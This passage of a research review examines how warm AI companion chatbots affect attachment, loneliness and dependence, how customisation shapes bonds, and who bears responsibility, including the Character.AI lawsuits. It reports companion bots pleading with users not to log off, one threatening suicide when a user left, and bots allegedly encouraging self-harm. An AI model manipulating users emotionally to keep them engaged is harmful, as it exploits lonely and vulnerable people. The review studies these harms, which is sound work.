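Sadness about the end of the week's conversations, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They also felt less understood by it each week, and this decline too was faster with warmer versions.

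The researchers also looked for behavioral signs of attachment. At the end, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time they spent on a goodbye. Still, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. Goodbyes were most common at a moderately warm setting but also fairly common at the coldest one, so the warm and cool groups did not clearly differ overall.

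Reliance depended more on the topic than on the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Warmth may partly substitute for memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cool one did.

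Warmth produced no discernible benefit to mental or social health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connections before and after the month. The warm and cool groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks.

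People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that discussing policy helped and discussing emotional topics had no effect, because only the policy group did better than people who had a single conversation. But that comparison was not randomised. The interval the paper gives for the policy group's gain (0.08 to 0.25) also isn't centred on its estimate of 0.09, so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong.

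### Liking, wanting and one person in 23

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when a gambler keeps going back to a machine they no longer enjoy.

The researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell during the month. They measured liking by the engagement and likeability ratings, and wanting by the sadness rating.

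| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. It reports a "number needed to harm" of 23 for warm versus cool chatbots, meaning that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, about one more would show this pattern. That is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that about 21% of people with a cool chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 25% of those with a warm one.

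The number falls to 11 when a warm chatbot for emotional conversations is compared with a cool one for policy debates. That is a difference of 1/11, or about 9.1 percentage points, which together with the odds ratio of 1.70 implies a rise from about 18% to 27%. This comparison is closer to how people use companions, but it measures the combined effect of changing the chatbot's manner and the topic.

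"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because about a fifth of people showed it even with a chatbot built to avoid a relationship. The classification also depends only on whether each person's estimated liking and sadness trended up or down, so someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 5 to 7 could count. The statistical method pulls each person's estimated trend towards the average. Because average sadness was rising, people whose sadness hardly changed would tend to count as wanting the chatbot more.

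The measure of wanting is debatable too. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week," but a person can be sad that something is over without wanting to go back to it. The wish to talk to the chatbot between sessions seems closer to wanting, but the researchers counted that as reliance, where warmth had a much smaller effect. The evidence for 23 is also fairly weak. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.05. The result for 11 is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

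### From the trial to real companions

The trial is good evidence that warmth causes attachment, because participants were randomly assigned to a version and 91% of those who started finished. It is weaker evidence about emotional dependence. The researchers set the number and length of conversations and paid people to complete them, so the trial could not show whether participants would struggle to cut down.

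Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. Their twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, less than the average Character.AI user spends on the platform in two days, by the company's latest figure. The chatbot had no jealous backstory, streaks or gifts, and participants didn't choose its manner, a choice that may affect how attached people become. They were a cross-section of adults, so the average result could hide serious harm to a few very lonely or unwell people. The trial could therefore understate the effect of a commercial companion on its heaviest users. It could also overstate the effect on people who would have stopped using a chatbot that bored them.

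Some evidence suggests that a research chatbot can stand in for a real companion chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to a plain study bot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their perceptions of it had begun to converge with those of their own companions. But people may bring their habits to any new bot, and the result doesn't show that the study bot would affect their lives in the same way.

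### Do companions relieve loneliness?

The best argument for warm companions is that they reduce loneliness, at least for a while. In an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people talked for 15 minutes to a caring companion, a businesslike assistant or a bot that could only do simple tasks such as arithmetic. All three ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.73 points out of 100 with the companion and 2.10 with the assistant, and did not fall with the simple bot. The main explanation was that people felt heard. They rated that feeling at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant.

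In another of the team's experiments, 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.64 before a chat to 30.74 afterwards. A control group that only filled in the daily survey also became less lonely over the week, at least as quickly. The reported gap between the groups implies that the control group's average was about 36, nearly the same as the chatbot group's level before each chat, so the relief seems to have mostly worn off by the next day. In the published version of the paper, which Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, the researchers claim only that companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week.

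UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a Canadian trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks chatting daily with a supportive bot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The bot eased negative mood, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that the paired students in what appears to be the same trial had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. After the trial, students were less likely to keep chatting with the bot than to keep texting their partner, so two weeks with a caring chatbot did not create a strong habit.

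The result is slightly better for Flourish, the wellness app that let users leave without pressure in the audit of farewells. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, loneliness fell slightly faster over the semester among students with the app than among those without it, and app users' sense of belonging improved. Both effects were very small (standardised coefficients of −0.03 and 0.04). They are still evidence that chatbots can give more than momentary comfort, although Flourish is not a typical companion.

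Benefits to mental health also seem to fade. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so there is little long-term evidence.

### How relief and dependence can occur together

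Suppose a man feels lonely most evenings. He feels better after talking to his companion chatbot, but by the next evening he is as lonely as before. Since each chat helps for a while, he has good reason to open the app again. A month later he may rely on it heavily and be no less lonely. Yutong Zhang, a Stanford researcher, calls this kind of companionship a "social snack", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

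The man is worse off if the chats replace something that would have helped for longer. If he used to ring his brother on those evenings, he has lost a person who could visit him, so he may need the companion more. The existing trials support separate parts of this account. De Freitas and colleagues found relief after each chat, and Kirk and colleagues found more attachment without better health, but neither team followed users to see whether nightly relief led to the loss of other support.

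Studies over longer periods are consistent with such a loss but can't establish it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or made more personal disclosures to them spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so a user may have lost friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also did not answer the second survey.

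Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found signs of influence in both directions. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more for company. More use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not a decline on a broader measure of social connection.

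*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people different chatbot voices and types of conversation. The trial detected no significant effects of either on loneliness, socialising or dependence. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less, but because they chose how much to use it, the trial can't show whether the extra use caused these differences. Loneliness fell slightly overall, though Fang and colleagues point out that without a group that used no chatbot, the season could explain the fall.

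The strongest evidence that chatbots can displace human contact comes from people who weren't looking for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which could have influenced their answers, and more of the one-day group dropped out. But if the result is right, a chatbot can reduce human contact without being warm, so making companions less warm would not remove the whole problem.

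For someone with no one to call, six points less loneliness every evening may be worth having even if the effect never lasts. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the Canadian trial, suggests that companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than to students surrounded by possible friends. The four-week trials of ordinary adults can't rule that out.

### The most attaching setting is a moderate one

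In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at a multiplier of +0.5, halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version (+1). That setting was also the most engaging, the most friend-like and the most likely to make people want AI companionship in future. At +1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, but they didn't test that explanation. The trial tested only five settings, so the exact peak is unknown, and +0.5 on this model has no fixed equivalent on another.

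A builder that screens only for extreme traits would therefore miss the characters most likely to create attachment. For example, a filter that catches characters who declare undying love in the first message would let through a character who is funny, asks how the interview went and mentions a bad day of its own, though the trial suggests that this character would create stronger attachment. Tests that count unsafe answers could miss it too, since Wei and colleagues found that friendly characters gave slightly fewer such answers. These findings don't show that extreme jealousy or possessiveness is safe, because the trial varied warmth, and a controlling character can harm users without making them fond of it.

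Ordinary products may already be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of about +0.28.

An operator that keeps whichever version of a companion people enjoy most will tend to choose a moderately warm one, which is also the kind users get most attached to. A test based on first conversations would exaggerate the advantage of warmth, since the gap in engagement shrank over the month. Builders would learn more by following the same users for several weeks and asking about reliance and time with other people as well as enjoyment. They might also find that a cooler default has little downside, because participants found the cool versions just as helpful and liked them more over time.

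## What changes when people choose or design their own companion?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the researchers decided how warm each person's chatbot would be, whereas users of commercial companions decide that themselves by picking a character from a library or writing one. People who customise a chatbot often say it feels like their own, and some feel responsible for it. That could make a companion harder to give up, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Control can also protect people, because they can tell a chatbot to be colder or to stop flattering them.

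Choosing or designing a companion might strengthen the bond in four ways:

| Proposed mechanism | Invented example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to a felt lack | A lonely man picks a character who is always loyal | Self-report |
| Effort that creates ownership | A user spends an evening on a backstory and values the companion more for it | Self-report, plus mixed experiments on avatars and apps |
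| Duty to one's own creation | A user feels that leaving the companion idle would be neglect | Self-report |
| A bot that seems to need care | The companion says it is frightened, and the user stays to comfort it | Mostly theory |

### What people say about the chatbots they customise

Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 adults in the US and UK why they had customised a chatbot and what difference it made. All had made lasting changes, such as adding custom instructions or creating their own character. The researchers sorted the written answers into themes. Most people wanted more useful practical help (83%), but 40% wanted emotional support or companionship. Smaller groups wanted the chatbot to challenge them more (19%) or to be more or less humanlike (14%).

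Many users described their chatbot as something they had made. One compared it to "watching your children succeed at hobbies and school". Others said their effort made them feel some responsibility to maintain the chatbot or keep using it. About four in ten let the chatbot help customise itself. One who wanted a best friend asked whether it would like a name, and explained, "I have to include their opinion." Others were unmoved, and one said that "beneath whatever shell I created" it was the same system.

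These are self-reports from a paid survey. Everyone surveyed had customised a chatbot, so the survey can't show whether customising creates a bond or whether people who want a bond customise more. Most participants were also describing a work tool. About 63% used ChatGPT or another OpenAI service, and only 5% used Character.AI.

Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 adult companion users in Australia, several of whom picked characters to match their mood or supply something they felt was missing. One woman switched characters depending on whether she was lonely or wanted loyalty. Another interviewee valued a character who would never tire of listening, whereas a real person might. Such a match can help people, and one interviewee said her character had helped her organise her thoughts over several months. But another noticed after a chat that he would rather talk to the character than to people,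 and said "that realization feels bad".

### Does effort create ownership?

People tend to value things more after working on them. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect, after the furniture that buyers assemble themselves. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested the effect of a very small amount of such work. They randomly assigned 162 US adults to a ten-minute chat with one of three bots: one with no picture, one with an animal picture that the participant chose from a set of seven, and one with a picture generated from the participant's description.

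People who had described their own animal for the bot's picture rated their rapport with the bot at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who had chosen a ready-made one. Brandt and Wang attribute the difference to the act of creation. However, neither group clearly differed from people whose bot had no picture, so the ready-made animals may have lowered rapport. Rapport was also the only one of seven outcomes on which the picture had a clear effect, and its p-value of .013 would not be significant after a strict correction for seven tests. The experiment did not test the effect of designing a personality.

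*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of fit and effort separately, though with apps instead of companions. A language model built apps to help people walk more, eat better or use their phones less. Some apps were tailored to the participant's answers about their interests, and some participants could ask for up to three revisions. Compared with people who got a generic app they couldn't revise, those with a tailored app felt more ownership of it, by 0.42 standard deviations, but those who could revise a generic app did not.

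That suggests fit matters more than effort, but people whose app was both tailored and open to revision showed no clear gain either, which neither explanation predicts. The comparisons were exploratory, with 60 people in each group. Each revision also rebuilt the whole app without using the current version, so a person who asked for one change might get others too. An earlier experiment on AI-written text, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, had the opposite result. More influence over the text increased people's sense of ownership, but personalisation alone did not.

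Ownership could matter even if it doesn't cause dependence. Skjuve and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had customised an AI were more forgiving of its mistakes. If the same is true of companions, users may put up with more from a jealous partner they wrote than from one they were given.

### Companions that seem to need care

People tend to seek comfort from someone reliable when they are distressed, which psychologists call attachment, and to offer comfort when someone else seems distressed, which is caregiving. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas argues that a companion can trigger both. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone in need.

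The evidence for attachment is stronger than the evidence for caregiving. Users keep companions close through the day, turn to them for comfort and are distressed when they lose them. Some also seem to draw confidence from them in other parts of their lives, though De Freitas considers the evidence for this more tentative. For caregiving, he relies mainly on the pleas that companion apps make when users say goodbye. These pleas show how the bots behave, but not that users respond out of care. In his own team's experiment with people new to the bot, guilt did not explain why they stayed.

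His theory makes two testable predictions. Pleas should hold people longer if personalisation or something else has first made them more attached, and a feeling of responsibility for the companion should help explain why some users see less of other people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also lists a tendency to make users protective as a harmful trait, but describes the causal links it proposes as speculative.

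Designing the companion might add to the effect. Suppose a woman writes a character called Tomas, who grew up in care and panics when people leave. When he begs her not to log off, she may stay both because he seems frightened and because she feels responsible for giving him that fear. Someone who picked Tomas from a library of existing characters would have only the first reason.

### Two weeks with a chosen character

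After the interviews, Deng and colleagues followed 102 Australian adults for 14 days. Participants talked for about ten minutes a day in the first week to characters they had picked from the 500 on the research platform, then stopped for the second week. The study covers 17,305 pairs of messages and replies. Nobody wrote their own character, so the results concern choosing a companion, not designing one.

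The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety at the start. They also sorted the characters into four roles. Chats with mentors and supportive friends raised mood in every group, by 0.25 to 0.75 points on a scale of emoji. The other two roles had more varied results:

| Average change in mood | Healthy (57 people) | Mainly anxious (12) | Mild distress (10) | High on all three (23) |
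|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | +0.19 | +0.80 | +1.17 | +0.31 |
| Romantic partner | +0.30 | +0.82 | 0.00 | −0.12 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that romance is an especially risky role for vulnerable people, but the only decrease in the table is small and not statistically significant. They also write that romance helped the anxious group less, although that group's gain of 0.82 is larger than any gain for the mentor or friend roles.

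Participants chose the roles themselves, which further weakens the comparison. If people match characters to their moods, as the interviewees did, someone who is already low may be more likely to chat with a lover character. The smallest group also had only ten members across four roles, so some averages may rest on two or three people. A better mood after a chat doesn't rule out harm. One interviewee vented to a harsh character whose replies "fueled" her anger, and she said it left her more likely to be blunt with people who crossed her.

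The study's most worrying claim is that relief during use hid a later worsening. Depressive symptoms fell in the two most distressed groups during the week of chatting. The study reports that symptoms then rose again in the mild distress group during the week without it. It gives a Z of 1.05 and a p-value of .040 for this rebound, but the two numbers don't match. Z measures how far a trend is from zero relative to chance variation, and in a two-sided test a Z of 1.05 means a p-value of about .29. Elsewhere, the paper gives a p-value of .296 for a Z of 1.04.

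The p-value is probably the error, because the reported Z fits the paper's figure for tau, a measure of a trend's strength. In this group's other two comparisons, Z is about 6.15 times tau (2.66 ÷ 0.432 and 2.10 ÷ 0.342). The rebound's tau is 0.174, which at the same ratio gives a Z of 1.07, very close to the reported one. A rebound of that size could easily be due to chance.

Both distressed groups had fewer depressive symptoms at the end of the two weeks than at the start. This isn't good evidence of a benefit, because the study had no control group, and people who score high once tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do in between. The anxious group's mood fell between the first and sixth days, but the researchers tested many pairs of days, and the fall over the whole week was not significant.

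Moderation software flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges, mostly for violence or harassment, compared with 6–12% in the other groups, so dark conversations were not a sign of distress either. A platform that counted violent scenes to identify vulnerable users would mostly flag people who were enjoying a story.

### When the operator changes the companion

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Some wrote of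 heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues found more signs of mourning and poor mental health in Reddit posts after the change than before it. They propose that users felt the original companion was gone, even though its name and face were the same. People judge whether someone is still the same person largely by their character and how they treat others, as relatives of people with dementia often do. On this account, letting users restore the old version helps because it returns the companion they lost.

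In surveys that De Freitas summarises, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests they were describing grief rather than annoyance with a product. But much of this evidence comes from Reddit forums for Replika users, where devoted users are likely to gather.

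None of this evidence shows that customising a companion made the loss worse, because the researchers did not compare people who had customised a lot with those who had customised little. People can also mourn a standard product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users described the loss much as people describe the death of a friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, which reports an analysis of 1,482 protest posts. Posts about Replika showed stronger signs of loss than posts about ChatGPT, but the two products differ in much more than customisation.

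The Replika case shows that an operator can override a user's design. Users had chosen the relationship and often paid for the traits, and the company overrode those choices overnight. The company had a serious reason, the regulator's concern about children, but the adults who lost a partner had no say. A shutdown is worse because it leaves no companion to restore. Scientific American describes a man who had created a companion called Anne on the app Soulmate, which shut down in 2023. He told a researcher, "I hope she can come back."

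### Control as protection

Some people customise a chatbot to keep it at a distance. One participant in Skjuve and colleagues' survey made theirs colder "so I feel a bit more in control". Another asked for a chatbot that would be "harsh on me" about unfinished tasks. A companion user could likewise instruct the character to encourage them to see friends, or never to ask them to stay after they say goodnight. Users know better than any operator which behaviour is unwelcome. About 70% of the survey participants revised their settings when the first attempt disappointed them.

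Users' instructions work less well against behaviour that comes from the model's training. One participant tried to stop a chatbot from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". Skjuve and colleagues call this "pseudo-autonomy", meaning that users feel in control while the provider still decides much of what the system does. Some participants trusted a chatbot more because they had set its tone and limits, although the researchers did not check whether it had become more reliable.

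Users may also not want limits when they need them. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people designing a tool to change their own behaviour may misjudge what will keep them using it. For example, someone can tell a companion at noon to send them to bed at midnight, then delete the instruction just before midnight. In Skjuve's sample, twice as many people wanted companionship as wanted pushback, so more control alone will not lead most people to a less warm companion. Control is still worth having, especially for people who already know what bothers them.

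### Build a companion or be given one

A randomised trial could separate these mechanisms by assigning new users to three groups. Each person in the first group would write their own companion. Each person in the second would get an exact copy of a companion written by someone in the first. Each person in the third would get a companion written by a researcher to match what that person said they wanted. All the companions would run on the same model, with the same memory system, for about two months.

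If the builders became more dependent than people with tailored companions, the likely reason would be the work of building. If both groups became more dependent than people with copies, the likely reason would be how well the companion suited its user. The copies control for differences in the characters people write. Without them, researchers couldn't rule out that builders became more dependent only because they had written clingier companions than the researchers would have.

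The participants should be new to companions. Hwang and colleagues found that people's feelings about their own companion strongly predicted how they saw a plain study bot, so experienced users would bring existing attachments into the study. A fourth group with no chatbot would show whether any of the companions did harm or good overall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had such a group, which played word games while others talked to Replika for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on social health, and four weeks after the study the word games were more habit-forming, according to De Freitas' summary.

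The trial would also need to measure harm separately from reliance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 chat histories donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. It found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the histories, but visible signs of harm in only 10.5%. Some histories ran to hundreds of messages, so a threshold of one such behaviour is easy to meet. A better test of dependence would be to ask all participants to stop for a week and see who finds it hard, and whether they see more of other people during that week.

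Researchers could use the same trial to test whether customization also protects users, by letting half of each group edit their companion whenever they liked and preventing the other half from making changes. The edits would show whether people use this control to make a companion more distant or more devoted.

Such a trial would need about 400 people per group, or 1,600 across four groups, to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on dependence. The number needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. With 60 per group, as in the experiment on apps, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

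## Who is responsible when a user-made character does harm?

When a character from a public library harms someone, the platform usually bears the most responsibility. It chose the base model, wrote the hidden instructions, could see the conversation and earned money from it. But this is a moral argument, and American courts have not resolved the legal question. The best-known lawsuit, against Character.AI, settled before trial, and the company is now selling its platform in bankruptcy.

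### Creator, platform, model maker or user

The argument for blaming the creator is that they wrote the character. A stranger wrote the Character.AI character that threatened suicide when a 21-year-old woman tried to leave it. Anyone who publishes a "possessive" boyfriend knows that other people will talk to it. But creators can't control what the model adds, and many are teenagers. In the simulated crises described earlier, a friendly character failed about as often as a bullying one, so even a careful creator could not have prevented much of that harm. Creators are most to blame when they intend the harm, as with a "coach" written to praise users for not eating.

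The platform has more control than a character's creator. It can change the model, the platform prompt and the filters for every character at once, and it can look for patterns across millions of conversations that no creator sees. It also profits when users return. In its defence, it can't read every character definition, and many users want dark stories. That excuses it for missing a particular bad character, but not for failures that occur across the whole library.

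When a user defines a character only briefly, behaviour trained by the model maker fills the gaps. A maker that sells a general model to thousands of businesses may know little about any one companion app. Its responsibility grows if it helped build the app or was warned about this use.

The argument for holding users responsible is that they chose the character and could have closed the app. It is strongest for adults who wrote their own companion and weakest for children and for people misled by the bot's claims about what it was.

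More than one party can be fully responsible for the same harm. For example, if a creator writes an abusive character to frighten teenagers and the platform ignores complaints about it, both can be fully to blame.

### How users divide the blame

For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. The participants attributed most of the harms they described to the platform. One used a Nomi companion to work through emotions, but it developed a sexual fetish that the participant could not stop. The participant deleted the companion after two or three weeks.

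A few participants had complained to companies and felt blamed by them. One said a lead developer would tell users that they "must have said it somewhere" and the AI had picked up on it. A Replika moderator suggested to another participant that they had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions. A third participant found that a service might refuse a request four times and comply on the fifth press of the retry button, and thought its developers probably knew this.

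But the participants did not want to leave everything to companies or regulators. One supported intervention in cases of suicide or child abuse but opposed rules that would "neuter the personality of the AI". Another accepted age limits but objected to giving names and birth dates to a verification company. One paying ChatGPT user felt punished when a safety system changed the chatbot's tone.

Eom and colleagues conclude that those with less control bear more responsibility, because platforms make the decisions and users live with the results. The interviews support this as a description of how committed users feel. But the researchers recruited only from Reddit communities for AI companionship, so they missed most people who had quit, and they did not compare what participants said with the companies' accounts. They also asked about users, platforms and regulators, so the study does not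 show how people would judge a stranger who wrote the character.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. (Daniel De Freitas is not the De Freitas whose research on companion apps appears above.)

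The events since then have very different legal weight:

| Date | Event | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Nothing yet; these are allegations |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of her claims proceed | The claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | No court finding on who caused the death |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI and its founders | Nothing yet; these are allegations |
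| October 2026 | Kentucky files an unredacted complaint | More detail, but still allegations |

In her May 2025 ruling on a motion to dismiss, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. She accepted that releasing the app could have created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers argued that all four defendants had a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to young people.

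Companies other than the platform may also be held responsible. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model, helped to integrate it into the app and supplied computing services. The judge let her argue that Google was a "component part manufacturer", like a firm that makes a faulty part for another company's car. The judge also let a claim of aiding and abetting proceed, partly because Google employees had allegedly warned in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critique of the ruling, law professor Goldman points out that the court could not yet consider what either company had done about those warnings. Google denies any role in developing Character.AI's products, according to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz,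 2026).

Because of the January 2026 settlement, no jury heard this evidence. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI also settled several other families' lawsuits that year. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so a settlement does not establish whether a company was liable.

Kentucky's case is a state enforcement action, so it doesn't depend on a single family's loss. The complaint has five counts, and the state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny. The state alleges that Character.AI presented itself as safe for young people while exposing minors to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves, and that it collected children's data without parental consent. The state cites characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* as evidence that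 the platform was built to entice children. Other users may well have written those characters, so the state is seeking to hold the platform responsible for what it hosts as well as what its model writes.

The unredacted version describes several conversations from 2025 in which bots insulted distressed users or encouraged them to hurt themselves. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how those chats came about, and someone testing the bots may have steered them. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't. But this was one reporter's attempt, made after the company had added safeguards, so it is weak evidence of what happened in 2025.

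### Is a bot's reply a product or speech?

Product liability law holds manufacturers liable for defective objects, such as a ladder that collapses. It does not normally cover ideas, so a publisher isn't liable as a manufacturer when a novel upsets someone. Conway held that Character.AI is a product where a claim arises from defects in the app, such as missing age checks or reporting tools, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats this as extending to chatbots reasoning that courts had already applied to social media.

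The companies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the US government. They argued that users have a right to receive the bots' words. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but left open whether the output was speech, saying she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was.

Critics of the ruling think chatbot output is obviously speech. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the hard question is who the speaker is. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the ruling mistaken. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes the judge's analysis as cursory and argues that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman cites an Illinois court that dismissed claims that the game platform Roblox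 was addictive, reasoning that speech doesn't lose protection by being engaging.

Goldman's most serious objection is that nobody can separate the app's defects from its content, because explaining the defects means discussing the content. This is a problem for claims about emotional pressure. A missing report button is clearly a design choice, but a companion's "Please don't leave, I need you" consists of words, so it might fall outside product liability under Conway's own distinction.

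The distinction between design and content is easier to apply when a plaintiff can point to a design choice that is separate from the chatbot's words. Chai's reward model chose among candidate replies by predicting which would keep the user talking, and a complaint about that method would apply regardless of the replies' content. xAI's instruction that its companion Ani be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" is harder to classify because it is a design decision made entirely of words. Courts need access to hidden prompts and training records to examine such choices.

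### Does immunity for users' content cover a bot's replies?

American websites have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law. A site is generally not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum. The immunity doesn't cover information that the site was responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

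The creator of a user-made character writes its name, tagline and greeting, and a platform that displays this text looks much like a forum. But the platform's own model writes the character's replies. In the invented bookshop example, Wren's creator wrote only that Wren was possessive, and the model came up with the complaint about Priya.

A platform could reply that its model is a neutral tool, and that the creator's definition and the user's messages determined what it wrote. This argument is fairly good when a bot repeats a line from its example dialogue. It is much weaker when the model added the harmful part, as with friend characters that become jealous contrary to their descriptions. It becomes harder to call a reply someone else's information as the model contributes more to it.

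The Garcia ruling did not settle whether Section 230 applies, because the defendants did not rest their motion on it. Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that showed the user's speed, because their claim concerned the filter and not anyone's post.

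### What happens when a platform is sold

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) lists lawsuits from families among the company's troubles. Bankruptcy can let a buyer take a company's technology and leave the old company to deal with claims. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) cites a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy for this reason. Disney had earlier demanded that the platform remove Disney characters.

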